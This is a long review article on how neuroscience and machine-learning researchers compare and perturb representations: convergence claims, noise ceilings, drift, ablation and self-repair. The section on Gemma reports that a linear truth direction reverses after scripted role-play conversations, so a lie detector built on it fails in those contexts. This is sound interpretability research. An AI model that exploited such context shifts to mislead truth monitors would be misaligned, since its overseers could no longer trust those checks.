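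*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about convergence, that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, then checked how many of those pictures' captions were also among the nearest neighbours of the original picture's caption in the language model. The overlap was greater for language models that predicted text better.

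Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so general-purpose models have fewer options. Larger models may also be more likely to find the best solution, and a bias towards simple solutions may steer them to the same one. They make the argument precise for an idealised world in which pictures and text both record every event without losing information. Some models learn which observations tend to occur together. In this world, the similarity they learn between events *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

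log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two events occur close together. It depends only on the events, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on text learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out much of what is in a picture, and more detailed captions did bring the two kinds of model closer together.

Other theoretical work suggests that convergence depends on the details of training. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) proves that independently trained networks can align perfectly under certain conditions, but that weight decay, a common technique for keeping weights small, prevents this. This may be compatible with the result that minimising the weights makes similarities unique, because in Braun's networks those similarities still depend on the form of the input. Two networks that receive the same information in different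 forms could therefore end up with different similarities.

Convergence may also be less significant than it appears. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that systems might converge mainly on the easiest features, which dominate similarity scores whether or not they matter most. This might explain why different network architectures match brain recordings about equally well. The researchers also consider a more optimistic explanation, that efficient computation and learning allow only a few workable representations.

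Model stitching gives evidence of similarity without relying on variance. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map, then test whether the combined network still works. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained on objects to one trained on places with little loss of performance. The later layers could therefore use the other network's activity, although the learned map may have hidden some differences.

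### The dispute over what converges

The overlap between vision and language models in the 2024 study reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is still well above the 10/1,023, or about 0.01, expected by chance with 1,024 pictures and 10 neighbours for each. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and full agreement was noise or a real difference.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more similar for purely statistical reasons. CKA between unrelated representations rises with the number of units. Researchers often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, recalculated the highest score each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded a threshold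 that nearly all the shuffled scores fell below.

This correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language-model performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA covers all the items instead of just near neighbours and also depends on numerical similarities. The researchers therefore compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Larger models shared more links even after the correction, but the trend weakened as they required closer agreement on the links' lengths.

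In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues questioned both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. About 88% of the shared links in the spanning trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeated a local measure. They also found that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove a trend in CKA, because the score expected by chance depends on the model. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. It did not reverse the trend when they compared models at a fixed middle or final layer. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the overall arrangement of items.

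Shi and colleagues also re-examined Koepke and colleagues' finding that neighbour overlap collapses when researchers test more items. In a larger set, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the same measure tests for finer agreement. The overlap was nearly stable in some comparisons when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. The collapse is therefore at least partly an effect of scale, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of items and neighbours.

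Even models with very similar representations may solve problems differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their representations were similar mainly in layers that process the input before the model reaches a decision, and the similarity was greatest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models were more similar to one another than trained models were. Shared architecture must therefore account for some of the similarity, and a high similarity score alone is poor evidence that models have learned the same things about the world.

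*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. Models might converge because they have learned the same misleading correlations, and the paper suggests looking at what representations do in tasks. Convergence would still be useful, since a decoder or later layer built for one system might work on another with little adjustment. But it would not show what either system computes. Two of Braun's networks with the same *W*₁ and different *W*₂ would score perfectly on every one of these measures and still produce different outputs.

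## Representations that change with context and over time

A similarity score usually compares one pattern of activity per stimulus in each system. This suits an image-recognition network, because the same picture always produces the same activity. But a monkey's neurons may respond differently the second time it sees a picture, because it is more alert or less thirsty than before. At NeurIPS, Lampinen suggested that the idea of a stable representation may be misleading for natural systems. Language models raise a similar problem, because their activity depends on everything earlier in the text.

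### Averaging over trials

Neuroscientists often present each stimulus many times and average the responses. This reduces random variation, but it also hides the effects of attention, memory and recent events. Suppose a neuron fires 8 spikes for a red apple and 2 for a green one while a monkey searches for red apples, and the reverse while it searches for green ones. If the two searches are equally common, the neuron averages 5 spikes for each colour and appears insensitive to colour, although colour strongly affects its response on every trial.

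Context can strongly affect how biological neurons respond. *Dynamic Social Adaptation of Motion-Related Neurons in Primate Parietal Cortex* describes 57 neurons that responded to one of a monkey's own movements. Only 23 of them kept this selectivity when the social situation involved conflict. Recent events also affect neural activity. Morcos and Harvey (2016) found in *History-dependent variability in population dynamics during evidence accumulation in cortex* that each cue a mouse saw and each choice it made altered activity in its parietal cortex for several seconds.

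Variation between trials can also have structure that random noise would lack. *Trial-by-trial variability in cortical responses exhibits scaling of spatial correlations* reports that deviations from the overall response were correlated across neurons in mouse visual and auditory cortex. The correlation is a reason not to dismiss the variation as measurement error, though it doesn't show that the mouse uses it.

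### Noise ceilings

A noise ceiling is an estimate of the largest share of variance that any model could explain, given the noise in the data. Researchers take the share that a model explains and divide it by the ceiling, so that they don't penalise the model for failing to predict noise. A common way to estimate the ceiling is to repeat each stimulus and count any change in the response between repetitions as noise.

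Suppose a neuron's responses have a total variance of 8, with 4 from the stimulus, 3 from context and 1 from measurement error. The three sources are independent, and context varies freely between repetitions. The method counts both context and measurement error as noise, which puts the ceiling at 4/8, or 50%. A static model, which predicts one fixed response per stimulus, can reach 100% of this ceiling by capturing all the stimulus variance. But a model that also received the context could explain 7/8 of the total variance, or 87.5%, so the static model captures only 4/7 of the explainable variance, or about 57%.

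Averaging 30 repetitions makes the omission even harder to see, because it reduces the context variance to 3/30 = 0.1 and the measurement variance to about 0.03. The stimulus then accounts for 97% of the remaining variance.

A ceiling of 4/8 is correct for a model that receives only the stimulus, but a model that reaches this ceiling may still not explain everything the neuron does. To estimate a higher ceiling, researchers need to measure the context, for example through pupil size, running speed or the events of earlier trials. If they don't record the relevant context, they may be unable to distinguish its effects from measurement error.

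### Ceilings based on other people

Researchers can also base a noise ceiling on other individuals' responses. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* used a model of responses shared across people as the ceiling for each person's responses to sentences. The reasoning is that a language model can't be expected to match someone's brain better than other people's brains do.

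Lampinen and colleagues object that two brains may compute the same feature in incompatible formats, like the two ways of computing XOR. Neither brain's activity would then fully predict the other's, and the ceiling would leave out part of what both brains compute. In their experiments, if the ceiling had been set by the similarity between the networks that computed sums modulo 2, the simple linear network would have scored above 100%, even though it couldn't compute those sums.

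In *A two-dimensional space of linguistic representations shared across individuals*, Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the brain's response to language is shared across people. Eight people listened to 200 sentences three times each during high-resolution fMRI. The researchers used the differences between repetitions to estimate the noise ceiling, which averaged 41.16% of the variance. They then found the main components of the responses in seven people and used them to predict the eighth person's responses to held-out sentences.

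Two components gave the best predictions, explaining 11.91% of the variance, or 28.94% of the ceiling. One component varied with how difficult a sentence was to process, and the other with how abstract its meaning was. If these predictions from other people had set the ceiling, a model that explained 11.91% of the variance would have looked perfect while missing about 71% of the repeatable response.

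Some of that remainder may be shared between people, because weak components are hard to detect with eight people and 200 sentences. The remainder may also contribute little to understanding language. But ceilings estimated from other people's data could be especially misleading for features that depend on a long context. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* found that representations of 16–32 seconds of conversation differed more between people than representations of 1–4 seconds.

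### Representational drift

Neurons' responses can also change over days or weeks, even while an animal performs a familiar task equally well. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze in which white or black walls at the start indicated whether to turn left or right, a task they had already learned and performed almost perfectly. On any given day, about 29% of active neurons predicted the trial type better than chance. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. Neurons usually gained or lost a preference, and fewer than 5% switched preference from one trial type to the other.

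The population as a whole was more stable. Decoders trained on each day's activity performed about equally well throughout the month. A decoder trained on one day was less accurate more than a week later, but still did better than chance.

*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi et al., 2020) reported more complete drift in piriform cortex, which many researchers thought identified smells. The team followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days and presented a set of odours every eight days. Within a day, one measurement of the neurons' response strengths explained 94% of the variance in another. This fell to 52% after eight days and 8% after 32 days. A linear decoder trained on the first day's early responses identified 74% of odours that day but only 33% on day 32, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy fell only modestly for decoders trained and tested on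 the same day, so the activity still distinguished the odours.

Changes in the input from the nose probably don't explain this result. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that responses in the olfactory bulb, which sends odour signals to piriform cortex, stayed relatively stable over months.

The amount of drift depends on the stimulus and on experience. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex (2024)* describes earlier recordings from mouse visual cortex in which responses to moving gratings stayed stable for weeks, while responses to natural films changed considerably. Schoonover's team measured the angle between activity vectors on different days. An angle of 90 degrees means the patterns are unrelated. Responses to odours that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with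 0.9 degrees for unfamiliar odours. In a separate group, the difference disappeared once daily exposure stopped.

One brain region can control drift in another. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which sends signals to the rest of the hippocampus. This markedly reduced drift in CA1, a downstream area. Drift in CA1 also occurred mainly around transitions between episodes, which random change at a constant rate would not explain.

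### How behaviour stays stable

The areas that receive drifting activity may be able to use it in the same way for a while, because only some neurons change at a time. Driscoll's decoders worked without adjustment for over a week, but their accuracy declined. This suggests that downstream areas would need to adjust as the activity changes to perform well for longer.

Drift may also preserve the relationships between patterns. Suppose odour A produces activity of (3, 0) and odour B produces (0, 1). A month later, A produces (0, 3) and B produces (1, 0). The distance between the two patterns is still √10, so RSA would show no change. But a fixed decoder that computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and treats a positive result as A would now get both odours wrong. Preserving distances could still make the decoder easier to correct, because a single transformation would work for every odour.

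In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this kind of drift. They recorded more than 110,000 neurons across four cortical regions as six mice moved through a figure-eight maze over 47 days. The correlation between activity patterns at the same location fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for those furthest apart. But the drift was consistent with a rotation or reflection of the activity, which preserves the distances between patterns.

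In piriform cortex, however, Schoonover and colleagues found that the relationships between responses to different odours changed, as well as the responses themselves. They question whether this area alone determines what an animal smells. Mice continued to flee from an odour that the researchers had paired with a shock, although its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours, so another area may have guided that response. This explanation is less convincing for Driscoll's mice, because inactivating parietal cortex reduced their performance from about 85% correct to just above chance.

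### Whether drift reflects behaviour or recording errors

Some apparent drift comes from changes in what the animal is doing. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2022) analysed recordings from mice that watched the same 30-second film in two blocks more than an hour apart. Between the blocks, activity in visual cortex changed most in the mice whose pupil size changed most, and stayed fairly stable in mice whose behaviour changed little. The results fitted a model in which behaviour and the stimulus contribute separately to activity, as context and stimulus do in the noise-ceiling example. Under this model, a change in behaviour can look like drift if the analysis includes only the stimulus.

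Those recordings covered hours, but behaviour can also change gradually over weeks. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 adults as they viewed images in six sessions over two to four weeks. Where people looked differed more between sessions that were further apart. The same picture may therefore give the visual system different input each time.

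Several studies still find drift after accounting for measured behaviour. Driscoll and colleagues modelled each neuron's activity using the mouse's position, running and other variables. Models fitted on one day predicted activity poorly weeks later. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* excluded the half of the changes in neurons' preferred orientation that behaviour affected most, and the overall drift barely changed. In Peters's recordings, removing the contribution of measured behaviour slowed the drift only slightly. Unmeasured behaviour could still contribute, but it seems unlikely to explain all of these results.

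Recording errors could also explain apparent drift. If an electrode moves, a researcher may unknowingly compare two different neurons. In Schoonover's recordings, the shape of a neuron's electrical signal on the first day had a median correlation of 0.97 with its shape on day 32, compared with 0.31 between different neurons. The difference in drift rate between familiar and unfamiliar odours is even stronger evidence against recording errors. Both sets of responses came from the same neurons in the same sessions, so losing track of neurons should have made both appear to drift at similar rates.

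### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Language models' representations can change within a few messages, even though their weights stay fixed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction that distinguished true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They gave the model yes/no questions with each of the two possible answers and trained a linear decoder on its activity as it processed the answer. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the decoder's score for answer *a* to question *q*, the margin is

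Σ[φ(*q*, true answer) − φ(*q*, false answer)]

where the sum covers all the questions. A true answer that scores 2 and a false one that scores −1 add 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, they add −3. A negative margin means that the decoder tends to rank false answers above true ones.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of wrong answers, and the margin became negative. The decoder might have been tracking the answer that the situation called for, which in ordinary conversation is usually the true one. They therefore trained a new decoder on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to distinguish true answers from false ones in both cases.

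They then inserted conversations written in advance, as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

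| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation (%) | Correct after the consciousness conversation (%) | Correct after the chakras conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | Not tested | 0 |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than results about a model's consciousness, for which the correct answers are open to dispute. A conversation that Gemma took part in had similar effects to the prewritten one.

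Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activity reflects the role it is playing, rather than a change in its knowledge or beliefs. In a scripted argument between two models, the margin moved back and forth as Gemma took each side. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much weaker effects. Alternatively, the direction may always have represented something like "what this character would say" rather than truth, though the two usually coincide. In either case, a lie detector based on this direction would give wrong results in these conversations.

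The evidence covers only a few conversations and models. The changes were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance even without an earlier conversation, so the researchers could not use it for the longer tests. The results still challenge the common assumption that each sparse autoencoder feature keeps the same meaning throughout a text. Lubana and colleagues raised the same concern in 2025.

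### Testing an intervention in more than one context

An intervention that works in one context may have no effect, or the opposite effect, in another. Suppose the next stage of processing computes *c* × *x*, where *x* is the activity along a direction and context sets *c* to 1, 0 or −1. Adding 2 to *x* raises the output by 2 in the first context, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it by 2 in the third. A researcher who averaged the three results would wrongly conclude that the direction had no effect.

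Lampinen's team found such a reversal in Gemma. They used a different direction, taken from activity just before the model answered, that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing the activity along this direction made "Yes" more likely. The same push still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation but made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation, so a push that has the intended effect after one long conversation may not have it after another. The experiment did not test the direction for true answers, which was taken from a different position in the text, so it does not show whether that direction affects what the model says.

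The effects of brain stimulation can also fade over trials or reverse with the animal's behavioural state, as in experiments cited by Zhang, Dzialecka and colleagues (2025) in *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*. One possible reason is that context changes how brain areas interact. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* reports that statistical links between neurons in parietal and prefrontal areas of macaques changed with task demands.

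Researchers can test whether a direction is stable by holding out whole contexts, not just individual questions or trials. Some of these contexts should separate the feature from whatever usually accompanies it, as opposite day separates true answers from expected ones. If a decoder fails in a held-out context, researchers can train a new one there. If the new decoder succeeds on held-out trials from that context, the information is still present in a different format, as it was in piriform cortex. In Gemma, they could train a decoder on some of the chakras questions after the chakras conversation and test it on the rest.

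Researchers need to report the size and sign of an intervention's effect separately for each context. In animals, alternating contexts within a session also helps, so that drift between days can't explain a difference between contexts. Zhang and colleagues built a system that maps neurons' preferences and stimulates selected neurons in the same session, rather than using preferences measured hours or days earlier. It can also wait for a particular pattern of activity before stimulating. In one experiment, mice had to distinguish rough from smooth sandpaper. When their neural activity predicted a mistake, the system stimulated neurons that preferred the correct texture. This moved the activity in the intended direction, but the researchers observed no change in the mice's choices.

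## Removing activity: lesions, inactivation and ablation

Removing part of a system tests whether the system needs that part for a particular task. Neuroscientists call a permanent removal a lesion and a temporary one an inactivation, while artificial network researchers usually call removal ablation. The part can be a brain area, a single unit or one direction in the activity, as when researchers removed grammatical information from BERT.

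Removing activity can distinguish systems that look the same in a recording. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) simulated two circuits, each with two areas, A and B. A sent signals to B in both circuits, but B sent signals back to A only in the second. The researchers built the circuits so that each neuron had almost the same average activity in both. Silencing B did not change how often A responded to the stimulus in the first circuit, but it made A respond slightly less often in the second.

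They also fitted two kinds of network model to recordings from these circuits. A standard model matched new recordings slightly better than a model with biological constraints, such as inhibitory neurons that connect only within their own area. But when the researchers silenced or activated B, the standard model's predictions of the change in A's response rate were off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the constrained model. How closely a model matched recorded activity was therefore a poor guide to how well it predicted the effects of these manipulations.

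### Removing activity from a brain

Researchers make permanent lesions by destroying tissue with surgery, a toxin or an electric current. They can also inactivate an area temporarily by injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons around the injection site but spares nerve fibres passing through it. Drugs like this act for minutes or hours. In optogenetics, researchers add light-sensitive proteins to neurons so they can silence an area within milliseconds.

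When researchers interpret the effects of a permanent lesion, they assume that the remaining areas of the brain have not reorganised by the time of the test. Brief silencing leaves little time for reorganisation, but researchers must still assume that the remaining areas work normally without their usual input.

Researchers can also remove or silence too much or too little tissue. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on auditory cortex, warns that silencing tissue beyond the target area can exaggerate the area's importance. Sparing part of the target can hide its importance, because the remaining part may be enough to perform the task.

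### Choosing a replacement value in a network

In an artificial network, researchers must replace the activity they remove with some value. Zero ablation sets the activity to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Resample ablation uses the same unit's activity on another input, often chosen at random.

Suppose one unit has an activity of 10 for every sentence. A second has an activity of 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The next stage adds the two and answers "plural" if the total is above 10, so plural sentences give 11 and singular ones give 9. The three replacements have different effects:

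| Replacement | Total after ablating the first unit | Total after ablating the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 or −1, always answers "singular" | 10, always answers "singular" |
| Mean | 11 or 9, always correct | 10, always answers "singular" |
| Resampled | 11 or 9, always correct | 11 or 9 at random, correct half the time |

Zero ablation is only appropriate if zero is a neutral value, which it isn't for the first unit because the next stage depends on a constant input of 10. Mean ablation keeps that constant and tests only whether the network depends on the unit's variation. It would correctly show that the first unit doesn't distinguish plural from singular, but wouldn't show that the network can't work without it.

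Mean ablation assumes that the average is neutral, but the unit may never take that value. The second unit's average is 0, which gives a total of 10 that no real sentence produces. Resampling avoids this problem for a single unit by using a value the unit had on another input, but that value may not fit the activity of the other units. It can also supply wrong information instead of removing information, so the network may make a confident mistake. The result also depends on which inputs supply the values. If they were all plural sentences, resampling the second unit would leave the answer to every plural sentence correct and make the answer to every singular one wrong.

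### Silencing one area can disrupt another

Silencing a brain area resembles zero ablation. If a downstream area relies on steady excitation from the silenced area, it may stop working even if it needed no information from that excitation.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found evidence for this in rats and songbirds. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, each using its own precise sequence of paw movements. Injecting muscimol into the motor cortex of five rats severely disrupted both the movements and their timing. Yet in earlier work, rats that had permanently lost a much larger part of motor cortex performed the same skill well when tested 5 to 10 days later.

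Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes a rat in which muscimol disrupted lever pressing. The researchers had accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days after the lesion, the rat pressed the lever as well as ever.

Otchy and colleagues targeted Nif, a small region of the zebra finch brain that excites HVC, an area essential for song. After they injected muscimol into Nif, the birds' songs lost their structure and resembled the babbling of young finches. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption probably wasn't caused by the drug leaking into HVC. But after the researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain, the birds began singing again two days later, and their songs were close to normal.

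To find out what happened soon after a lesion, the team lesioned Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In 4 of 11 birds, this destroyed more than 80% of Nif. HVC's activity outside song fell sharply in these birds, then recovered over several hours. They resumed singing after a little over an hour on average, but some of their songs were badly degraded, and HVC's activity during singing was very different from before. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and by the third, HVC's activity matched its original pattern as closely as normal drift in the recordings allowed. Birds with more damage to Nif had larger changes in HVC's activity, which suggests that the loss of input caused the disturbance.

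Otchy and colleagues simulated how HVC might have recovered, modelling it as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach the threshold for firing, and activity often died out before the end of the chain. When each neuron gradually lowered its threshold to restore its usual firing rate, the whole chain worked again. The two-unit network could recover from zero ablation of its first unit in the same way if the next stage lowered its threshold from 10 to 0. The real birds' songs slowed down and broke off early before they recovered, as the simulation predicted, although other mechanisms could have contributed.

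Otchy and colleagues call a circuit permissive if a behaviour requires the circuit to be active at the time but does not depend on any information from it. An instructive circuit provides information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. Silencing a circuit is not enough to show which kind it is, because silencing removes both any information the circuit provides and its excitation of the rest of the system.

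### Whether the animals relearned the skill

Neuroscientists usually attribute recovery after a lesion to the animal relearning the task with other circuits. If that were true here, the silencing experiments would accurately show the area's normal role in the task, which the lesions would understate.

The researchers chose these skills partly because they could prevent the animals from practising them. The rats had no access to the task while they recovered, yet each rat's paw movements returned in the same form as before. The finches with lesions on both sides did not sing until the second day, by which time their songs had recovered. The birds with lesions on one side resumed singing within hours, so they could practise, but the timing of activity in their HVC recovered mainly overnight.

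A brain may still reorganise without practice. Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* describes a 2024 study in which finches regained their songs after brain damage without practising. The researchers attribute the recovery to rewiring. Recovery without practice rules out ordinary relearning but not every form of compensation. In Otchy's finches, HVC's original activity returned, which makes a new way of producing the song less likely. There is no similar recording from the rats, whose circuits for this skill were still unknown.

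Otchy and colleagues note that rats need motor cortex to learn the skill, so a lesion before training would have given a very different result from one after it. Scientific American's report wrongly suggests that the damaged circuit was never involved.

### Parts that can replace each other

A removal experiment can also miss a part that does contribute. Suppose two units both have an activity of 5, and the next stage outputs the larger of the two activities. Setting either unit to zero leaves the output at 5, so a researcher who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Setting both to zero reduces the output to 0.

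Removing the units both separately and together helps to show how the next stage combines them:

| Next stage computes | Both intact | Without *a* | Without *b* | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| *a* + *b* | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| min(*a*, *b*) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two removals have independent effects, as with *a* + *b*, removing both has an effect equal to their sum. A joint effect larger than the sum, as with max(*a*, *b*), suggests that each part can stand in for the other. A joint effect smaller than the sum, as with min(*a*, *b*), suggests that the system needs both parts, so removing the second does no further damage. Redundancy can also be partial, as when *a* is 5 and *b* is 3, and removing *a* reduces the maximum from 5 to 3.

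The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each seem able to compensate for the loss of the other in controlling eye movements. Each has a direct route to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a guide to permanent and temporary lesions in animals, permanently destroying either area causes only temporary problems with rapid eye movements, while destroying both causes lasting ones.

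In a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues, mice had to remember through a short delay which way to lick. Activity in premotor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but when they silenced both sides, information about the movement did not recover by the end of the delay.

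*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* uses this experiment to show how removing activity in different ways can distinguish between explanations. When either side was silenced, the other kept the plan and restored it in the silenced side. If each side had relied only on its own activity, silencing it should have erased the plan there, and if the two sides had been unable to work separately, silencing one should have disrupted the other. Li's team also cut the main connection between the hemispheres in some mice and found that each side could maintain preparatory activity alone.

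One-sided silencing can still impair behaviour, however. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* describes work by Guo and colleagues in which silencing one side of the same area during the delay biased mice towards licking on the silenced side. The intact side may need time to restore the plan. If so, silencing that lasts until the movement would impair behaviour more than silencing that ends earlier.

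### Decisions that survive inactivation

Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys change their firing gradually as evidence for a decision accumulates, so many neuroscientists thought LIP might compute the decision. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea in monkeys that judged which way a pattern was moving and reported their choice by looking at one of two targets.

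The researchers first measured choice probability, which indicates how well a neuron's activity predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same. Chance is 0.5. Neurons averaged 0.70 in LIP but only 0.54 in the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to visual motion. Based on these correlations alone, one would expect LIP to matter more.

Inactivating MT with muscimol reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% across six sessions. Inactivating LIP reduced sensitivity by only 3.7% across 21 sessions, too little to distinguish from chance, and did not bias the monkeys towards either target.

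Recordings confirmed that the drug had silenced LIP neurons, and in a separate task with no right answer, the monkeys chose targets on the affected side about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues found no change in performance, within or across sessions, that suggested other areas were compensating. In six further sessions, they placed both targets on the affected side, which should have limited help from LIP in the other hemisphere, and still found no clear effect.

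In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiments had left too much of LIP working. They mapped the relevant neurons in four monkeys, inactivated about 1.5 times as much tissue, and looked closely at the first 100 trials. All four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. The bias gradually faded and had almost disappeared by 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened in later sessions.

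Averaging over a whole session could have hidden this effect, but Katz and colleagues had checked for changes within sessions, so differences in timing alone don't explain why they found nothing. Jeurissen and colleagues propose that other neurons in LIP compensated more quickly in the earlier study because more of them remained active. Results from their fourth monkey fit this explanation. They inactivated its LIP using engineered receptors that respond to a drug, and larger doses of the drug caused larger biases. In Katz's monkeys, however, the muscimol dose made no difference. The tasks also differed, and no experiment has yet fully separated these explanations.

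Even the positive result doesn't show that LIP accumulates evidence. Inactivation consistently shifted choices towards one side but did not consistently make the monkeys less sensitive to the evidence. A similar shift could occur if LIP affected how attractive each target was. But LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and also carries evidence for both choices, which may have kept the monkeys sensitive to the evidence.

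### Self-repair in language models

Language models can also compensate for a missing part, even though their weights stay fixed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a language model as it recalled facts. Another attention layer often compensated, so the output changed less than the ablated layer's own contribution would suggest. The model was trained without dropout, which would have rewarded it for coping with missing units.

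This is called self-repair, but it doesn't require the network to detect damage. Suppose two attention heads add 4 and 2 to the score of the correct word, and a later component subtracts half of the total. The final score is 6 − 3 = 3. Without the first head, it is 2 − 1 = 1. The score falls by only 2, although the head contributed 4, because the later component has less to subtract. McGrath and colleagues found late layers that lowered the score of the most likely word in roughly this way.

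In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda extended the work to ordinary text and to several model families and sizes. They ablated one attention head at a time. Later parts of the network usually made up for some but not all of the loss, and sometimes overcompensated. The amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts.

Part of the effect came from normalisation, a step that rescales activity to a standard size before the output. If two heads contribute 3 and 4 along directions at right angles, the total activity has a length of 5. Rescaling it to a length of 1 turns the contributions into 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher ablates the first head, the second head's contribution becomes 1, even though its output before rescaling is still 4. Small groups of neurons in later layers accounted for more of the repair.

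*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* compares self-repair with the songbird experiments, since in both cases the result of a removal depends on how the rest of the system responds. But in the finches, the disturbance in HVC made Nif look more important for song than it was, whereas self-repair in language models makes a head's contribution look smaller than it normally is. Self-repair also takes place within a single run of the network, so it affects even the first test, whereas the monkeys needed hundreds of trials to overcome their bias.

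Researchers can measure self-repair more directly in a network than in a brain. They calculate how much a head adds to a word's score when the network is intact, then subtract the drop in that score after the head is ablated. In the first example, the difference is 4 − 2 = 2. A ranking of heads based only on ablation would leave out this difference.

### Lesioning a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers with 3,510 transistors, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours". They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each game.

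Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which the chip uses for many purposes. A transistor can be necessary for only one game because that game needs a certain operation when it starts. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of the 385 were specialized for Donkey Kong.

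The experiment was easier than a lesion study in a brain in some ways, because the chip has no plasticity to complicate the results and Jonas and Kording could remove any transistor cleanly. But it was a severe test of the method because they recorded only whether a game started, a much cruder measure than neuroscientists normally use. The simulation was too slow to play the games for any useful length of time. They accept that removing a larger part, such as the whole graphics chip, might have revealed a rough division of functions, and that a task with only one kind of computation would have made the lesions easier to interpret.

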